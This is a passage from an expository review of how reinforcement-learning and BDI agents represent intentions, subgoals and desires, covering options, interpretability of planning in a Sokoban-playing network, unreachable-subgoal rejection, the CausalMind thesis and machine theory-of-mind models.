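Other failures clearly come from a lack of ability. In Touati and colleagues' tests, one set of training data for a four-legged robot was so poor that even agents trained on it with the correct rewards did badly, so a better description of the task would not have helped. The agent that had only learned to stand still has the same problem.

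An agent may also have the knowledge a goal requires but no way to receive the goal. Letcher and colleagues studied a simulated arm whose values held enough information to reach a target speed, but its goals had no entry for speed, so nobody could directly ask it for one. Even an agent that reads a goal correctly and has the skill to reach it may pursue something else if training has given it tendencies that override the input.

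## How does an agent represent an intention?

A robot with the goal "be at the red mug" still has to choose a room and keep heading for it. The state that makes it do this counts as an intention only if it selects one of the courses of action the robot finds attractive, persists for several steps and limits what the robot does in the meantime. It must also change when there is a good reason, such as the robot seeing the mug somewhere else.

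Engineers have built intention-like states into agents as options and subgoals. Researchers have also found a stored plan in a network that learned only from reward.

### Options

An *option* is a policy with a starting condition and a stopping condition. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, introduced the term, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls options the most widely used formalism for actions that extend over time. An option has three parts:

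$$o = \langle I, \pi, \beta \rangle$$

$I$ is the set of states in which the agent may start the option, $\pi$ is the policy it follows while the option runs, and $\beta(s)$ is the probability that the option ends when the agent reaches state $s$.

For the corridor robot, the option "go to the left-hand room" could start anywhere in the corridor. Its policy is to drive left, and $\beta$ is 0 in the corridor and 1 in the room. When the option ends, a higher-level policy chooses another, such as "go to the right-hand room" if the left-hand one is empty.

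The robot has to remember which option it chose, because at the same spot and with the same beliefs it drives left under one option and right under the other. *Compositional Behavioral Semantics for State Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the active option as part of the agent's memory. A robot that decides afresh at every step has no such memory, which is why options are a good candidate for intentions.

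Whether an option ends for good reasons depends on $\beta$. If $\beta$ were 0.1 everywhere in the corridor, the robot would sometimes abandon its plan by chance. A designer can instead make the option end when a specific event occurs, such as someone carrying the mug past the robot. The simplest options depend only on the current state, but Sutton and colleagues also allow options that depend on everything that has happened since they started. Such an option can time out, so the robot could give up on a jammed door after 20 pushes.

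### The costs of committing and of reconsidering

Suppose the robot has taken one step to the left and is now two steps from the left-hand room and four from the right-hand one. It then sees someone carry the mug into the right-hand room. If it turns round at once, its return is $0.9^3 \approx 0.73$. If its option can end only inside a room, it has to drive two steps left and then six steps back, for a return of $0.9^7 \approx 0.48$. Committing for too long reduces its return by about a third.

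Sutton and colleagues' remedy is for the agent to compare, at every step, the value of continuing its current option with the value of choosing again. If choosing again is worth more, the agent interrupts the option. They prove that this never lowers the expected return, and raises it wherever the agent has some chance of interrupting. In one of their examples, an agent crosses an open space using seven options, each of which heads straight for a landmark. The best route that follows every option to its end takes 600 steps. With interruption, the agent cuts the corners and takes 474 steps, while the shortest possible route takes 425.

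An agent could even choose again among its options at every step, but then it would no longer be committed to anything. Sutton and colleagues point out that the options would still help it calculate values quickly.

The theorem assumes that reconsidering takes no time, which is reasonable if the agent has already calculated the values and only has to look them up. Suppose instead that each decision takes the robot one time step. If it decides once and then drives three steps to the mug, the reward arrives on the fourth step and the return is $0.9^3 \approx 0.73$. If it decides before each of the three moves, the reward arrives on the sixth step and the return is $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$.

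Reconsidering an intention takes time, so it can be a mistake even when it would lead to a better choice. Say the robot is one step to the left when new evidence lowers its probability for the left-hand room to 0.3. Allowing for the trip to the other room if the first is empty, carrying on is worth 0.60 and turning round is worth 0.63. If reconsidering takes a step, turning round is worth only 0.56, so the robot does better to carry on without reconsidering. *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (Kinny and Georgeff, 1991) tested hand-built agents and found that performance depended on how often an agent reconsidered and how quickly its environment changed.

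These figures also complicate the test for intention, which was to give the robot weak evidence for the right-hand room and see whether it holds its course. After one step to the left, even a robot that constantly reconsiders without penalty will carry on until its probability for the left-hand room falls below about 0.33, because that room is now closer. To detect commitment, an experimenter must give the robot evidence that makes turning round slightly better from its current position, then check whether it carries on anyway.

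*Plans, Planning, and Intention*, an abstract for a 2026 conference, argues that reinforcement learning challenges two of Bratman's main claims: that forming an intention ends deliberation, and that it moves the agent from asking what to do to asking how to do it. A model-based agent deliberates by simulating sequences of actions, so by the time it has chosen an end, it has already considered the means. This is a good description of how such a robot might arrive at "left". But the robot still needs to commit to its choice afterwards, because if it is penalised for each decision, it gains by not running the simulation again at every step.

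### Subgoals from a higher-level controller

In a *hierarchical* agent, a high-level policy chooses among options or subgoals, and a low-level policy turns the choice into movements. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of such agents, describes the high-level policy as giving a probability to each option in the current state. With a final goal $g$, the two levels work like this:

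$$\omega \sim \pi_h(\cdot \mid s, g), \qquad a \sim \pi_l(\cdot \mid s, \omega)$$

In the mug example, the high level might pick the subgoal $\omega$ = "left-hand doorway", and the low level would then drive there. The low level receives only the subgoal, so the subgoal selects a course of action and limits what happens next.

The subgoal may not persist, however. In *Abstraction for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Wibault, Goldie and colleagues (2026) point out that hierarchical agents trained on fixed data usually draw a new subgoal at every step. Designers then don't need to specify a stopping condition, but the agent is no longer committed to a subgoal. The robot keeps heading for the left-hand doorway only because the high level selects the same subgoal each time. If the evidence for both rooms were equal, the high level might draw "left" on one step and "right" on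 the next, leaving the robot wavering in the middle of the corridor.

These agents still benefit from subgoals. When a goal is far away, value estimates may be little help in choosing which way to move next, and a nearby subgoal shortens the problem for both levels. So we can't infer from an agent's success with subgoals that it has intentions.

Wibault and colleagues' agents also learn subgoals like "the corner directly ahead" instead of "corner A", by grouping situations that call for similar movements. What an agent learns at one corner then helps it at the others. On complex tasks, these agents outperformed both non-hierarchical agents and those with fixed subgoals. One internal state may therefore stand for different places at different times, so a probe for "corner A" could miss the agent's intention.

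### A plan in a network that learned only from reward

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the agent has to push four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. It cannot pull boxes, so a single push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, investigated whether an agent with no explicit world model solves these puzzles by planning. To count as planning, the agent had to form sequences of future actions, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on the result.

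Their agent is a recurrent network called a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), trained on 250 million moves. It has three layers and updates its memory three times before each move, with each update called a tick. The memory has the same layout as the board, and each layer stores 32 numbers for every square.

The researchers probed this memory for two concepts. One was whether the agent would step onto a given square later in the game and, if so, from which direction. The other was whether it would push a box off that square and, if so, in which direction. Each concept has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. The correct value depends on what the agent does later, so the researchers could label the squares only after each game ended.

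The main probes were linear and took as input only the 32 numbers for a single square in one layer of the agent's memory. Bush and colleagues trained them on 3,000 games and tested them on 1,000 others. As a control, they trained similar probes on the board, to test whether a probe could predict the agent's future moves without reading the agent's memory. The memory probes did far better. Adding the neighbouring squares as input helped the control probes a lot but the memory probes only a little, so the agent seems to store each part of the plan at the square it concerns.

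The decoded moves usually form connected routes on the board from boxes to targets, sometimes with a gap. Several routes grow at once, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In some games, the agent replaces a direct route that turns out to be blocked with a longer one. In others, it changes which target a box is going to. These are selected examples, but the researchers also measured the improvement over 1,000 games by making the agent stand still for the first five steps. Over the 15 extra ticks this gave it, the decoded plan matched the agent's later moves more and more closely.

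To find out whether the agent used the plan, Bush and colleagues edited it. They designed levels with a short route and a long route, on which the agent normally takes the short one. Then they added the probe's pattern for "never" to the memory at squares on the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An edit succeeded only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made edits of similar size with patterns from untrained, random probes. They tested 200 levels for the agent's own route and 200 for the route of a box:

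| Layer edited | Agent's route, trained probe | Agent's route, random probe | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The decoded plan therefore guides the agent's behaviour, which a probe alone could not establish. The researchers also examined copies of the network saved during the first 50 million moves of training. Copies from which they could decode the plan more accurately tended to benefit more from extra computing time.

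In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave a team of AI research agents the same question and a trained Sokoban agent, but no internet access. The team recovered an average of 75.8 per cent of the original findings over three runs. It did best on the probing results and missed that plans grow from both ends. The replication is only partly independent, because Chung worked on both papers and the AI models may have seen the original in training. But other AI research systems, built on the same or similar models, recovered at most 19.2 per cent, so memory is unlikely to explain most of the team's success.

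### Does the stored plan behave like an intention?

Bush and colleagues repeated the "never" edit at every step, so their experiment doesn't show whether the agent would have kept the new plan once the editing stopped. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. They trained a similar agent and could predict its box moves 50 steps ahead with over 90 per cent accuracy. By editing the plan, they could lock the agent into one of two equally good routes. When they imposed a worse route and then stopped editing, the agent usually formed a better plan and followed it.

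An intention should behave much like this, settling the choice between equally good options and giving way to a clearly better one. But Taufeeque and colleagues edited only the square where the box or agent currently was. The rest of the agent's memory still held information that contradicted the edit, so the agent may have been returning to its old plan instead of rejecting the new one.

The agent also delays committing to a plan. At the start of some levels, it walks in a circle without touching a box, even though every step reduces its reward by 0.1. Its plan is worse than usual when it starts circling, and improves faster while it circles. When the researchers made the agent wait for six steps at the start, about three quarters of the early circles disappeared. The agent had apparently learned to accept the penalty in exchange for more time to plan, since it can't undo a bad push.

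Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found a simpler form of the plan in the same kind of network. Many of the numbers stored for each square stand directly for a move, such as "push the box on this square to the right". The researchers call these *path channels*. To test whether the agent relies on its stored plan or works out a new one at every step, they erased what the path channels had carried over from the previous step and let the network refill them from its latest observation. The agent's solve rate fell by 57.6 per cent. Erasing the 37 other channels reduced it by only 10.5 per cent, whereas erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3 per cent. This is the best evidence that the plan persists from one step to the next.

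The 2025 paper also explains how the network selects and drops plans. If two routes from a box are equally good, the channels for different directions suppress one another, and a slight advantage for one route soon grows until the other disappears. When the researchers cut the connections behind this suppression, both routes stayed active. If an obstacle blocks a route, a negative signal spreads back along it and erases it, so an alternative can emerge.

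The network can hold a move for later without interfering with the present one. When two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, separate long-term channels store the second move in advance, and the short-term channels take it over once the first box has passed.

The stored plan thus meets all four conditions for an intention, though it isn't fully separate from the agent's evaluation of its options. The strength of a path channel helps decide which route the agent takes, much as a value would, but it doesn't reflect the penalty for each step. The agent tends to prefer short routes because they connect a box to a target sooner, and the researchers exploited this to make it take the longer of two routes. The 2024 study also found no sign, with low confidence, that the agent gives each complete plan a value and picks the highest. Evaluation therefore has the weakest support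 of Bush and colleagues' three requirements for planning.

Most of this evidence comes from one type of network, whose grid-shaped memory suits a game played on a grid. The main features of the 2025 analysis also appeared in four other networks of that type. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a different type of network and in a small version of Pac-Man. They leave open whether a general-purpose agent would learn to plan in an arbitrary environment.

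### Subgoals that cannot be reached

People can desire things they know to be impossible, but they can't sensibly intend to get them. Agents that generate their own subgoals often fail to rule out impossible ones. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, 2025) describes how planning agents generate impossible targets and treat them as achievable without checking. The thesis compares the remedy to how the human brain rejects delusional intentions.

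*Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning* (Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes targets that can never occur from those that are real but out of reach. For the corridor robot, standing inside a wall would be an impossible target. If the robot had gone through a one-way door, a spot back on the other side would be real but out of reach.

The researchers built a game to study both problems. The agent has to find a sword and a shield, avoid lava, and then reach a monster. It can't put either item down, so once it has the sword, it can never return to a situation without it. A planner that overlooks this may choose such a situation as an intermediate step towards the monster.

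Ordinary training tends to leave this mistake uncorrected. Agents often learn about goals by *hindsight relabelling*, which treats a state they happened to reach as if it had been their goal. Every goal they learn about this way is one they reached, so they get little or no practice at recognising goals they can't reach.

Zhao and colleagues add an evaluator that estimates how many steps the agent would need to reach a target. After a step from $s$ to $s'$, it updates its estimate for target $g$:

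$$D(s, g) \leftarrow 1 + D(s', g)$$

$D(s', g)$ counts as 0 if $s'$ satisfies the target, and as infinite if the attempt ends there without satisfying it. If the target is a doorway, the estimate is 1 on the square next to it, and so becomes 2 on the square before that. If the target is a spot inside a wall, no state counts as 0, so the estimate keeps rising. The evaluator learns a probability for each number of steps rather than a single estimate, so the planner can check whether it can reach a target within a given time.

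The evaluator also needs examples of unreachable targets. In the main experiments, half its training targets came from the same attempt, a quarter from other attempts at the same task, and a quarter from the planner's own proposals. Targets from other attempts help because the agent may have picked up the sword first in one attempt and the shield first in another. Combining the two can teach the evaluator that an agent with only the sword will never have only the shield.

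The researchers added the evaluator to Skipper, an agent that plans over a network of imagined states. They trained it on 50 layouts of the game and tested it on new ones, some with more lava. About 3 per cent of the targets it generated were impossible and about 5 per cent were real but out of reach. With the evaluator, Skipper judged reachability more accurately, chose unreachable subgoals less often and succeeded more often on the new layouts. The evaluator also helped LEAP, an agent that plans whole sequences of subgoals, where one impossible subgoal can make the plan fail.

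Adding the evaluator didn't change the task, so some of Skipper's original failures on new layouts came from false beliefs about what it could reach. Someone who saw only that the agent was heading for the wrong place might have attributed those failures to its desires.

The drawback of rejecting a subgoal is that the agent then has to generate another or explore at random. The method also covers only subgoals that describe states to reach, so it doesn't apply to a subgoal like "make this signal as large as possible", which has no end state.

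## What happens when beliefs, desires and intentions are built as separate modules?

Bush and colleagues had to search a network for something that worked like an intention. The programmer of a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent doesn't have to do that, but still has to decide where the agent's desires come from and when it should drop them. Few researchers have tried to make agents learn either of these things.

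### The BDI reasoning cycle

Suppose the corridor robot is heading for the left-hand room when its camera picks up the mug on the right. A BDI robot goes through four steps before it moves again. *Belief revision* reconciles the existing beliefs with the new observation, so "the mug is on the left" becomes "the mug is on the right". *Option generation* produces desires that fit those beliefs and the robot's current intentions, such as reaching the mug or recharging. *Filtering* picks the desires to adopt as intentions and leaves out any that are unachievable or that clash with one another. *Plan selection* then finds a course of action.

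Rens and Moodley (2018), in *A Hybrid POMDP-BDI Agent Architecture with Online Stochastic Planning and Plan Caching*, set out the cycle as a loop. With $o$ for the observation and $\pi$ for the plan, its central lines are

$$B \leftarrow \text{revise}(B, o), \quad D \leftarrow \text{options}(B, I), \quad I \leftarrow \text{filter}(B, D, I), \quad \pi \leftarrow \text{plan}(B, I)$$

The last step doesn't take desires as an input, so they affect the plan only through the intentions they lead to. Both middle steps take the old intentions as an input, which lets the programmer make those intentions persist to some degree. In lecture slides by Wooldridge, Parsons and colleagues (2017), for example, an agent whose first attempt fails will normally try another plan for the same intention. A robot that finds one door jammed should look for another door before it gives up on the mug. Many programs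 also check whether to run the two middle steps.

The plan usually comes from a library that the programmer wrote in advance. According to *Planning in BDI agents*, this makes the cycle fast but limits the agent's flexibility. For example, the robot can't get past a jammed door if the library has no plan for one.

### Translating between plans and policies

A BDI agent makes a plan for the state it is in, whereas a policy specifies an action for every state. Simari and Parsons (2006), in *On the relationship between MDPs and the BDI architecture*, show how to convert each into the other. They assume that both kinds of agent face the same states, actions and transition probabilities, and that beliefs play the same role in both. They argue that rewards and desires "can be effectively ignored", because a reward is only a means of finding a policy and a desire is only a step towards an intention.

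The procedure for getting a plan from a policy starts at the agent's current state and follows the policy, assuming every action has its most likely result, until it reaches a state that is better than those around it. That state becomes the intention, and the actions along the way become the plan. If the robot's policy is to drive left everywhere in the corridor, the procedure gives the plan "left, left, left" and the intention "be in the left-hand room".

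In the other direction, they number the steps of the plan. For a plan worth 1, the three "left" actions get values of 1, 2 and 3, and everything else gets 0. A standard algorithm then spreads values to the remaining states, so that a robot knocked off its path heads back to it. Simari and Parsons call these numbers rewards, but their only use is to guide the robot along the plan. If the robot collected them as rewards, it could get more by shuttling back and forth than by reaching the mug, like the robot with the doorway bonus. The numbers are chosen to reproduce the plan, so the 2 halfway down the corridor doesn't mean that the robot wants to be there.

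The BDI agent's plans are guaranteed to match the optimal policy only if the agent always chooses the best intention and the best plan for it, and breaks ties the same way the policy does. These conditions are very hard to meet when actions can fail, because the agent has to choose the best intention before it has worked out how much effort each one would take or how likely it is to succeed.

A policy made from one set of plans also goes out of date when the agent changes its intention. Simari and Parsons solve this by working out what the agent would decide in every possible state, which takes at least as much computation as solving the decision problem directly. The resulting policy also doesn't preserve the agent's commitments unless the state includes the agent's current intention.

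### A minefield agent that learned its plans

Tan, Feng and Ong (2010) combined BDI modules with reinforcement learning in an agent that navigates a minefield, in *A self-organizing neural architecture integrating desire, intention and reinforcement learning*. Tan, Ong and Tapanuj (2011) did the same in *A hybrid agent architecture integrating desire, intention and reinforcement learning*.

Bosello, Ricci and Pau explain in *Integrating BDI and RL* that the agent stores each goal as a list of target numbers, along with a function that rewards it according to how close it is to them. In the corridor, the target might be the mug's coordinates, and the reward would rise as the robot approached them. The agent calculates its reward from a desire it already has, whereas in Turner's account reward helps to create an agent's desires.

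A reactive module learns which actions are valuable in which situations. The intention module records the sequences of actions the reactive module produces and links them to the goal and the circumstances. The agent can then carry out a recorded sequence as a routine plan, with less sensing along the way. Each plan has a confidence level, which reflects its chance of success and changes with the outcome of each use. If no plan is available, the reactive module chooses the actions.

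Both papers tested two ways of combining the modules and report that the agent learned plans efficiently and performed robustly by mixing planned and reactive actions. This is evidence that an agent can learn its own plans, which BDI programmers usually have to write. The agent learned plans and the values of actions but not goals, so the results aren't evidence that an agent can learn what to want.

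Later work kept a similar division of labour. *Intention progression with temporally extended goals* lets programmers mix hand-written plans with learned policies, so a person can specify the order of tasks while reinforcement learning handles the detailed movements.

### An agent whose desires grow stronger

Rens and Moodley's agent combines the BDI cycle with planning under partial observation. Its belief store holds a belief state, its desire store holds a number for each goal showing how intensely the agent wants it, and its intention store holds the goals the agent is currently pursuing. An earlier version in *Hybrid POMDP-BDI* (Rens and Meyer, 2015) could pursue only one goal at a time.

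The designer gives each goal $g$ a weight $W(g)$ and a function $\sigma_g$ that scores how well a situation satisfies it, from 0 to 1. While the agent is not pursuing a goal, its desire for that goal grows at every step:

$$D(g) \leftarrow D(g) + W(g)\,\left[\,1 - \sigma_g(B)\,\right]$$

Suppose recharging has a weight of 0.5. If the robot's battery is low and the satisfaction score is 0.2, its desire to recharge grows by 0.4 per step. If the score is 0.9, the desire grows by only 0.05 per step. Desire levels never go down, but only the differences between goals matter. In the version that checks for conflicts, the most strongly desired goal becomes an intention if it is compatible with existing intentions.

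The agent drops an intention if it isn't making enough progress towards it, provided it has another to pursue. In the experiments, progress was too slow if satisfaction rose by less than 0.05 per step on average over the recent past. Rens and Moodley give the example of an agent that wants a snack but has had its wallet stolen. It stops trying to get the snack, but its desire for one keeps growing, so it will try again later.

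The agent stores its beliefs and desires separately, but the intensity of a desire depends on what the agent believes. The satisfaction score is an average over the states the agent considers possible, so a robot that wrongly believes its battery is full will stop building up a desire to recharge. Intensity helps decide which goals the agent pursues, but its planner then weighs those goals using the designer's fixed weights rather than their intensity.

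In one test, the agent had 100 actions to visit the four corners of a six-by-six grid and collect 12 scattered items. With all the weight on collecting, it picked up 11 items on average. With equal weights on all five goals, it visited each corner 2.2 to 2.5 times but collected only 0.6 items. Rens and Moodley describe the agent's dedication to each goal as proportional to the goal's weight, but in this test, reducing the weight on collecting to a fifth reduced the number of items collected to about an eighteenth.

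In the other test, the agent had two goals: keeping a battery pack within a voltage range and charging the batteries. With equal weights, the pack was in range 65.8 per cent of the time when the agent could pursue both goals at once, and 53.6 per cent when it had to pursue one at a time. Raising the weight on staying in range from 0.5 to 0.8 reduced the 65.8 per cent to 56.6 per cent. This is probably because the pack needs charged batteries to stay in range, and the agent pursued both goals together 42 per cent of the time, down from 82 per cent.

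The designer supplied the goals, their weights, the satisfaction functions and the model of the world. The tests therefore show how the agent balanced its desires, but they did not require it to learn a desire from experience and apply it somewhere new.

### How often agents learn their desires

Agiollo and Omicini surveyed 98 papers that use machine learning in BDI agents or in agents with similar parts. Of these, 81 deal with representing beliefs, planning or both. Only three use machine learning to filter intentions, and none uses it to generate options.

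The survey covers fifteen papers that deal with representing desires. Its text discusses all fifteen and its table lists them, but the text gives the count as six without explanation. Five of the fifteen are theory-of-mind models, which are mainly about what other agents want. Most of the others rely on a language model that keeps the agent's desires in a text memory or in the model's internal activity, often with little discussion of how.

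These counts reflect what researchers have worked on, not how well learned desires perform. Agiollo and Omicini suggest that researchers have avoided option generation because its output has to be reliable, and a language model may propose options that make no sense given the agent's beliefs. They also note that many agents now generate options implicitly, somewhere between the observation and the plan. Many of the papers don't describe their agents in BDI terms, so the counts partly depend on how the survey assigned the agents' components to modules.

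Only 25 of the 98 papers describe agents that keep updating their learned models during use. In the other 73, any learned desires would stay fixed after training, even if the agent's circumstances changed.

### CausalMind and the desire that outlasted its goal

In the master's thesis *CausalMind*, Lejeune (2025) tried to learn how an agent's beliefs, desires and intentions change. *CausalMind* builds on MindForge, an agent originally designed for Minecraft, which stores all three as text. At each step, MindForge gives a language model the old text and a new observation, and the model fills in a template with the updated states. Lejeune argued that the template only imitates causal reasoning, and replaced this step with a model that learns what causes each state to change.

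In the main version, the model converts the belief, desire and intention into 32 numbers each. A *normalising flow*, a neural network that can run in reverse, turns these 96 numbers into variables that should each capture a separate cause of change. The observation alters some of them, and the model converts the result back into text.

Lejeune trained the model on several hundred thousand examples that a program had generated by rule, rather than by reinforcement. In one example, the agent has a potato in its hand, and its desire and intention are both to slice it. The agent then observes a sliced potato. The correct new belief is "sliced potato is in my hand", the desire is "goal is achieved" and the intention is "No action". If the agent hasn't finished its task, the correct desire stays the same.

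On the first set of examples, the model generally predicted desires better than intentions or beliefs, though the language model Gemini 2.0 Flash did better overall. Lejeune then made a larger and more varied set, in which a single action called "Move Around" replaced six movements. Predictions of beliefs and intentions improved on this set, while those of desires stayed about the same. The average score was 0.95 for intentions and 0.73 for desires.

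When Lejeune looked only at cases where the agent had just achieved its goal, the score for desires fell from 0.73 to 0.20. The model kept repeating the old desire, as if the agent still wanted to slice a potato it had already sliced.

The average hid this failure because desires rarely changed in the data. In about 90 per cent of the examples, the correct next action was "Move Around", which normally means the agent is still working on its task and should keep its desire. In the thesis's sample cases, an achieved goal comes with "No action", so achieved goals probably make up no more than a tenth of the data. If so, a program that always copied the old desire would score about 0.9, higher than the trained model, without ever recognising success.

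The score for intentions was misleading for the same reason. It fell from 0.95 to 0.36 when Lejeune left out the cases where "Move Around" was correct, and the model still gave answers close to "Move Around" in the remaining cases. A model that scored 1 on "Move Around" and 0.36 on everything else would average about 0.94 on data like this.

Lejeune also measured how strongly each input influenced the update. Almost all the influence came from the previous action, and very little from the belief or the desire. The model represented each state separately but hardly used the agent's beliefs when updating its desire.

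This failure differs from goal misgeneralisation, which concerns new situations. CausalMind's model kept a desire for too long on test examples from the same generator as its training examples. The failure may also be partly one of belief, since "goal is achieved" describes the state of the world as well as a change in what the agent wants.

Lejeune then tested the whole agent, CausalMind, in a simulated kitchen. It picked up an egg in 80 per cent of attempts, compared with 90 per cent for a reimplemented MindForge. MindForge fried an egg in 20 per cent of attempts, and CausalMind never did. Because the trained model couldn't tell when a task was finished, CausalMind relied on a separate critic to move it on to the next one. The critic often judged tasks finished too early. For example, it would judge an egg cooked when it was in a pan on a cold stove, and the agent would abandon a goal it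 hadn't achieved.

The agent's desires came from another module, which used a language model to break the overall task into subgoals. Some of these subgoals, such as flipping the egg, were impossible in the simulator. Agiollo and Omicini expect this kind of error from language models that generate options.

A version of CausalMind that merged beliefs, desires and intentions into one representation did worse than the version that kept them separate, and Lejeune takes this as evidence for separating them. But even in the separated version, the stored intention did little to guide the agent. The trained model output something close to "Move Around" at almost every step, and a language model then translated this into a command for the simulator. When the agent did something more useful, it was because the language model had translated the output into a different action.

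## How well do agents represent the desires and intentions of others?

A robot that shares a building with other robots has to predict what they will do, and knowing what they want helps. Psychologists call the ability to work out what others want *theory of mind*. An observer can assume that other agents act rationally and reason backwards from their actions to their beliefs and desires. Alternatively, it can learn from examples how agents tend to behave.

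### Reasoning backwards from behaviour

*Inverse reinforcement learning* looks for a reward that would explain observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and produces behaviour. More than one reward usually fits. If a robot drives past a blue mug to get to a red ball, a reward for red things explains this better than a reward for mugs. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) proposed a similar account of how people understand one another's actions.

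The simplest versions assume the agent knows everything about its surroundings. But people act on false beliefs, so an observer has to infer beliefs and desires together, and many combinations fit the same action. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011), in *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, give the example of Harold, who walks to the library on a Sunday and finds it locked. He may want a book and believe the library is open. Or he may be almost sure it is closed, but need the book so badly that he tries anyway. If he is carrying a book due back tomorrow, he may know the library is closed and be heading for the night drop box.

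*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) studied how people handle this problem. In its main example, a student leaves his office to find lunch. Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food trucks visit the campus, but there are only two parking spots. The student can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far spot. He walks past the Korean truck and round the building, sees the Lebanese truck, and goes back to the Korean truck. People who watch this conclude that he wanted Mexican food most, even though the Mexican truck never appears, and that he thought it was probably in the far spot.

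A short calculation gives the same answer. Suppose each truck is equally likely to be his favourite, and he acts in line with his preferences 90 per cent of the time. He would walk past the Korean truck with probability 0.1 if Korean were his favourite and 0.9 otherwise, and turn back from the Lebanese truck with probability 0.1 if Lebanese were his favourite and 0.9 otherwise. Multiplying the two probabilities for each possible favourite gives 0.09 for Korean, 0.09 for Lebanese and 0.81 for Mexican, so the probability that he prefers Mexican is $0.81/0.99 \approx 0.82$.

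This calculation takes for granted that he thought his favourite might be behind the building. Suppose instead that we don't know what he thought, but we do know that he dislikes Lebanese food. He is standing beside the Korean truck, where lunch is worth 50 to him. The far spot is 10 steps away and each step costs him 1. If $p$ is his probability that the Mexican truck is there and $w$ is what Mexican food is worth to him, going to look is worth

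$$p\,(w - 10) + (1-p)(50 - 20)$$

This is more than 50 whenever $p\,(w-40) > 20$. If he is 80 per cent sure of finding the truck, he will go as long as Mexican food is worth more than 65. If he is only 40 per cent sure, it has to be worth more than 90. We can't tell from his walk alone whether he was confident of finding the truck or just very keen on Mexican food.

The full model handles this by giving a probability to every combination of belief and desire:

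$$\Pr(B, D, P, S \mid A) \propto \Pr(A \mid B_1, D)\,\Pr(B_1 \mid P, B_0)\,\Pr(P \mid S)\,\Pr(B_0, D, S)$$

$B_0$ and $B_1$ are the student's beliefs before and after he looks, and $B$ stands for both. $D$ is his desires, $P$ is what he sees, $S$ is the actual situation and $A$ is what he does. From right to left, the terms give how plausible the combination was beforehand, what he would see in that situation, how that would change his beliefs, and how likely he would then be to act as he did. Better actions are more likely in the model but not certain, so it allows for some mistakes.

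Sixteen people rated the student's desires and initial beliefs in 73 scenes, and Baker and colleagues compared their average ratings with the predictions of several models:

| Model | Correlation with desire ratings | Correlation with belief ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Student always knows where the trucks are | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Formula based on direction of movement | 0.62 | 0.77 |

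An observer who ignores beliefs therefore also gets desires wrong. Ignoring the effort of walking makes desires harder to infer too, because a long detour is then no sign of a strong desire. The movement formula did well on beliefs, but only after the researchers fitted ten weights to people's ratings. In a second experiment, people used a man's path to infer where each food cart was parked. The full model's predictions correlated with their answers at 0.91, compared with 0.61 for a refitted movement formula.

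The full model matched people's desire ratings more closely than their belief ratings. Small changes to the layout of a scene also affected people's belief ratings much more than their desire ratings, as the model predicted. Baker and colleagues had already found the closer match on desires in 2011. They suggest that actions often indicate directly what someone wants, as when a hand reaches for a glass, whereas no movement indicates as directly what the person thinks is in it. Desires can therefore be easier for an onlooker to identify than beliefs. The student was an animated figure with no desires of his own, so these experiments test whether the model matches human judgement, not whether that judgement is correct.

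The method also works only if the agent is roughly rational. The researchers left out five scenes in which the student took a route that no combination of beliefs and desires would justify. Working out what a rational agent would do is also too slow in most large environments.

*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) argues that we can often predict people without considering their beliefs and desires. At a pedestrian crossing, for example, we only need to know the routine "wait for the green light, then go". The paper's method, ROTE, uses a language model to write short programs that would reproduce an agent's behaviour so far, then gives more weight to the programs that fit it best. In a grid world and a household simulator, it was up to 50 per cent more accurate than the alternatives, which included a method that infers beliefs and goals. It also predicted human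 players' moves in the grid world as accurately as people did.

The artificial agents in the grid world followed hand-written programs, which suits ROTE, but the household robot was still predictable even though a language model controlled it. A routine should predict an agent well for as long as the agent sticks to it. But an observer who knows that the robot wants the mug can also predict that it will look for another door if the door to the mug jams.

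### Learning to predict other agents

In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) trained an observer, ToMnet, without building in assumptions about how rational agents behave. Its *character net* condenses recordings of an agent's past episodes into a short list of numbers. Its *mental state net* does the same for what the agent has done so far in the current episode. Its *prediction net* uses both lists to predict the agent's next action, the object it will eventually take and the places it will visit.

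The researchers trained the three parts together on many different agents. The network's weights came to reflect what the agents had in common, while the character net's list recorded how each one differed. In one experiment, agents with fixed preferences among four objects moved through small mazes containing them. After watching an agent for one episode, the ToMnet could predict which object it would go for in a new maze.

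The researchers then penalised a fifth of the agents heavily for moving, so these agents tended to take the closest object. If the ToMnet had seen an agent make a long detour to an object, it predicted that the agent would seek the same object from anywhere in a new maze. If the agent had taken the nearest object, the ToMnet's prediction was less certain. The ToMnet had learned from examples to treat effort as evidence of desire, whereas Baker and colleagues had built this principle into their model by hand.

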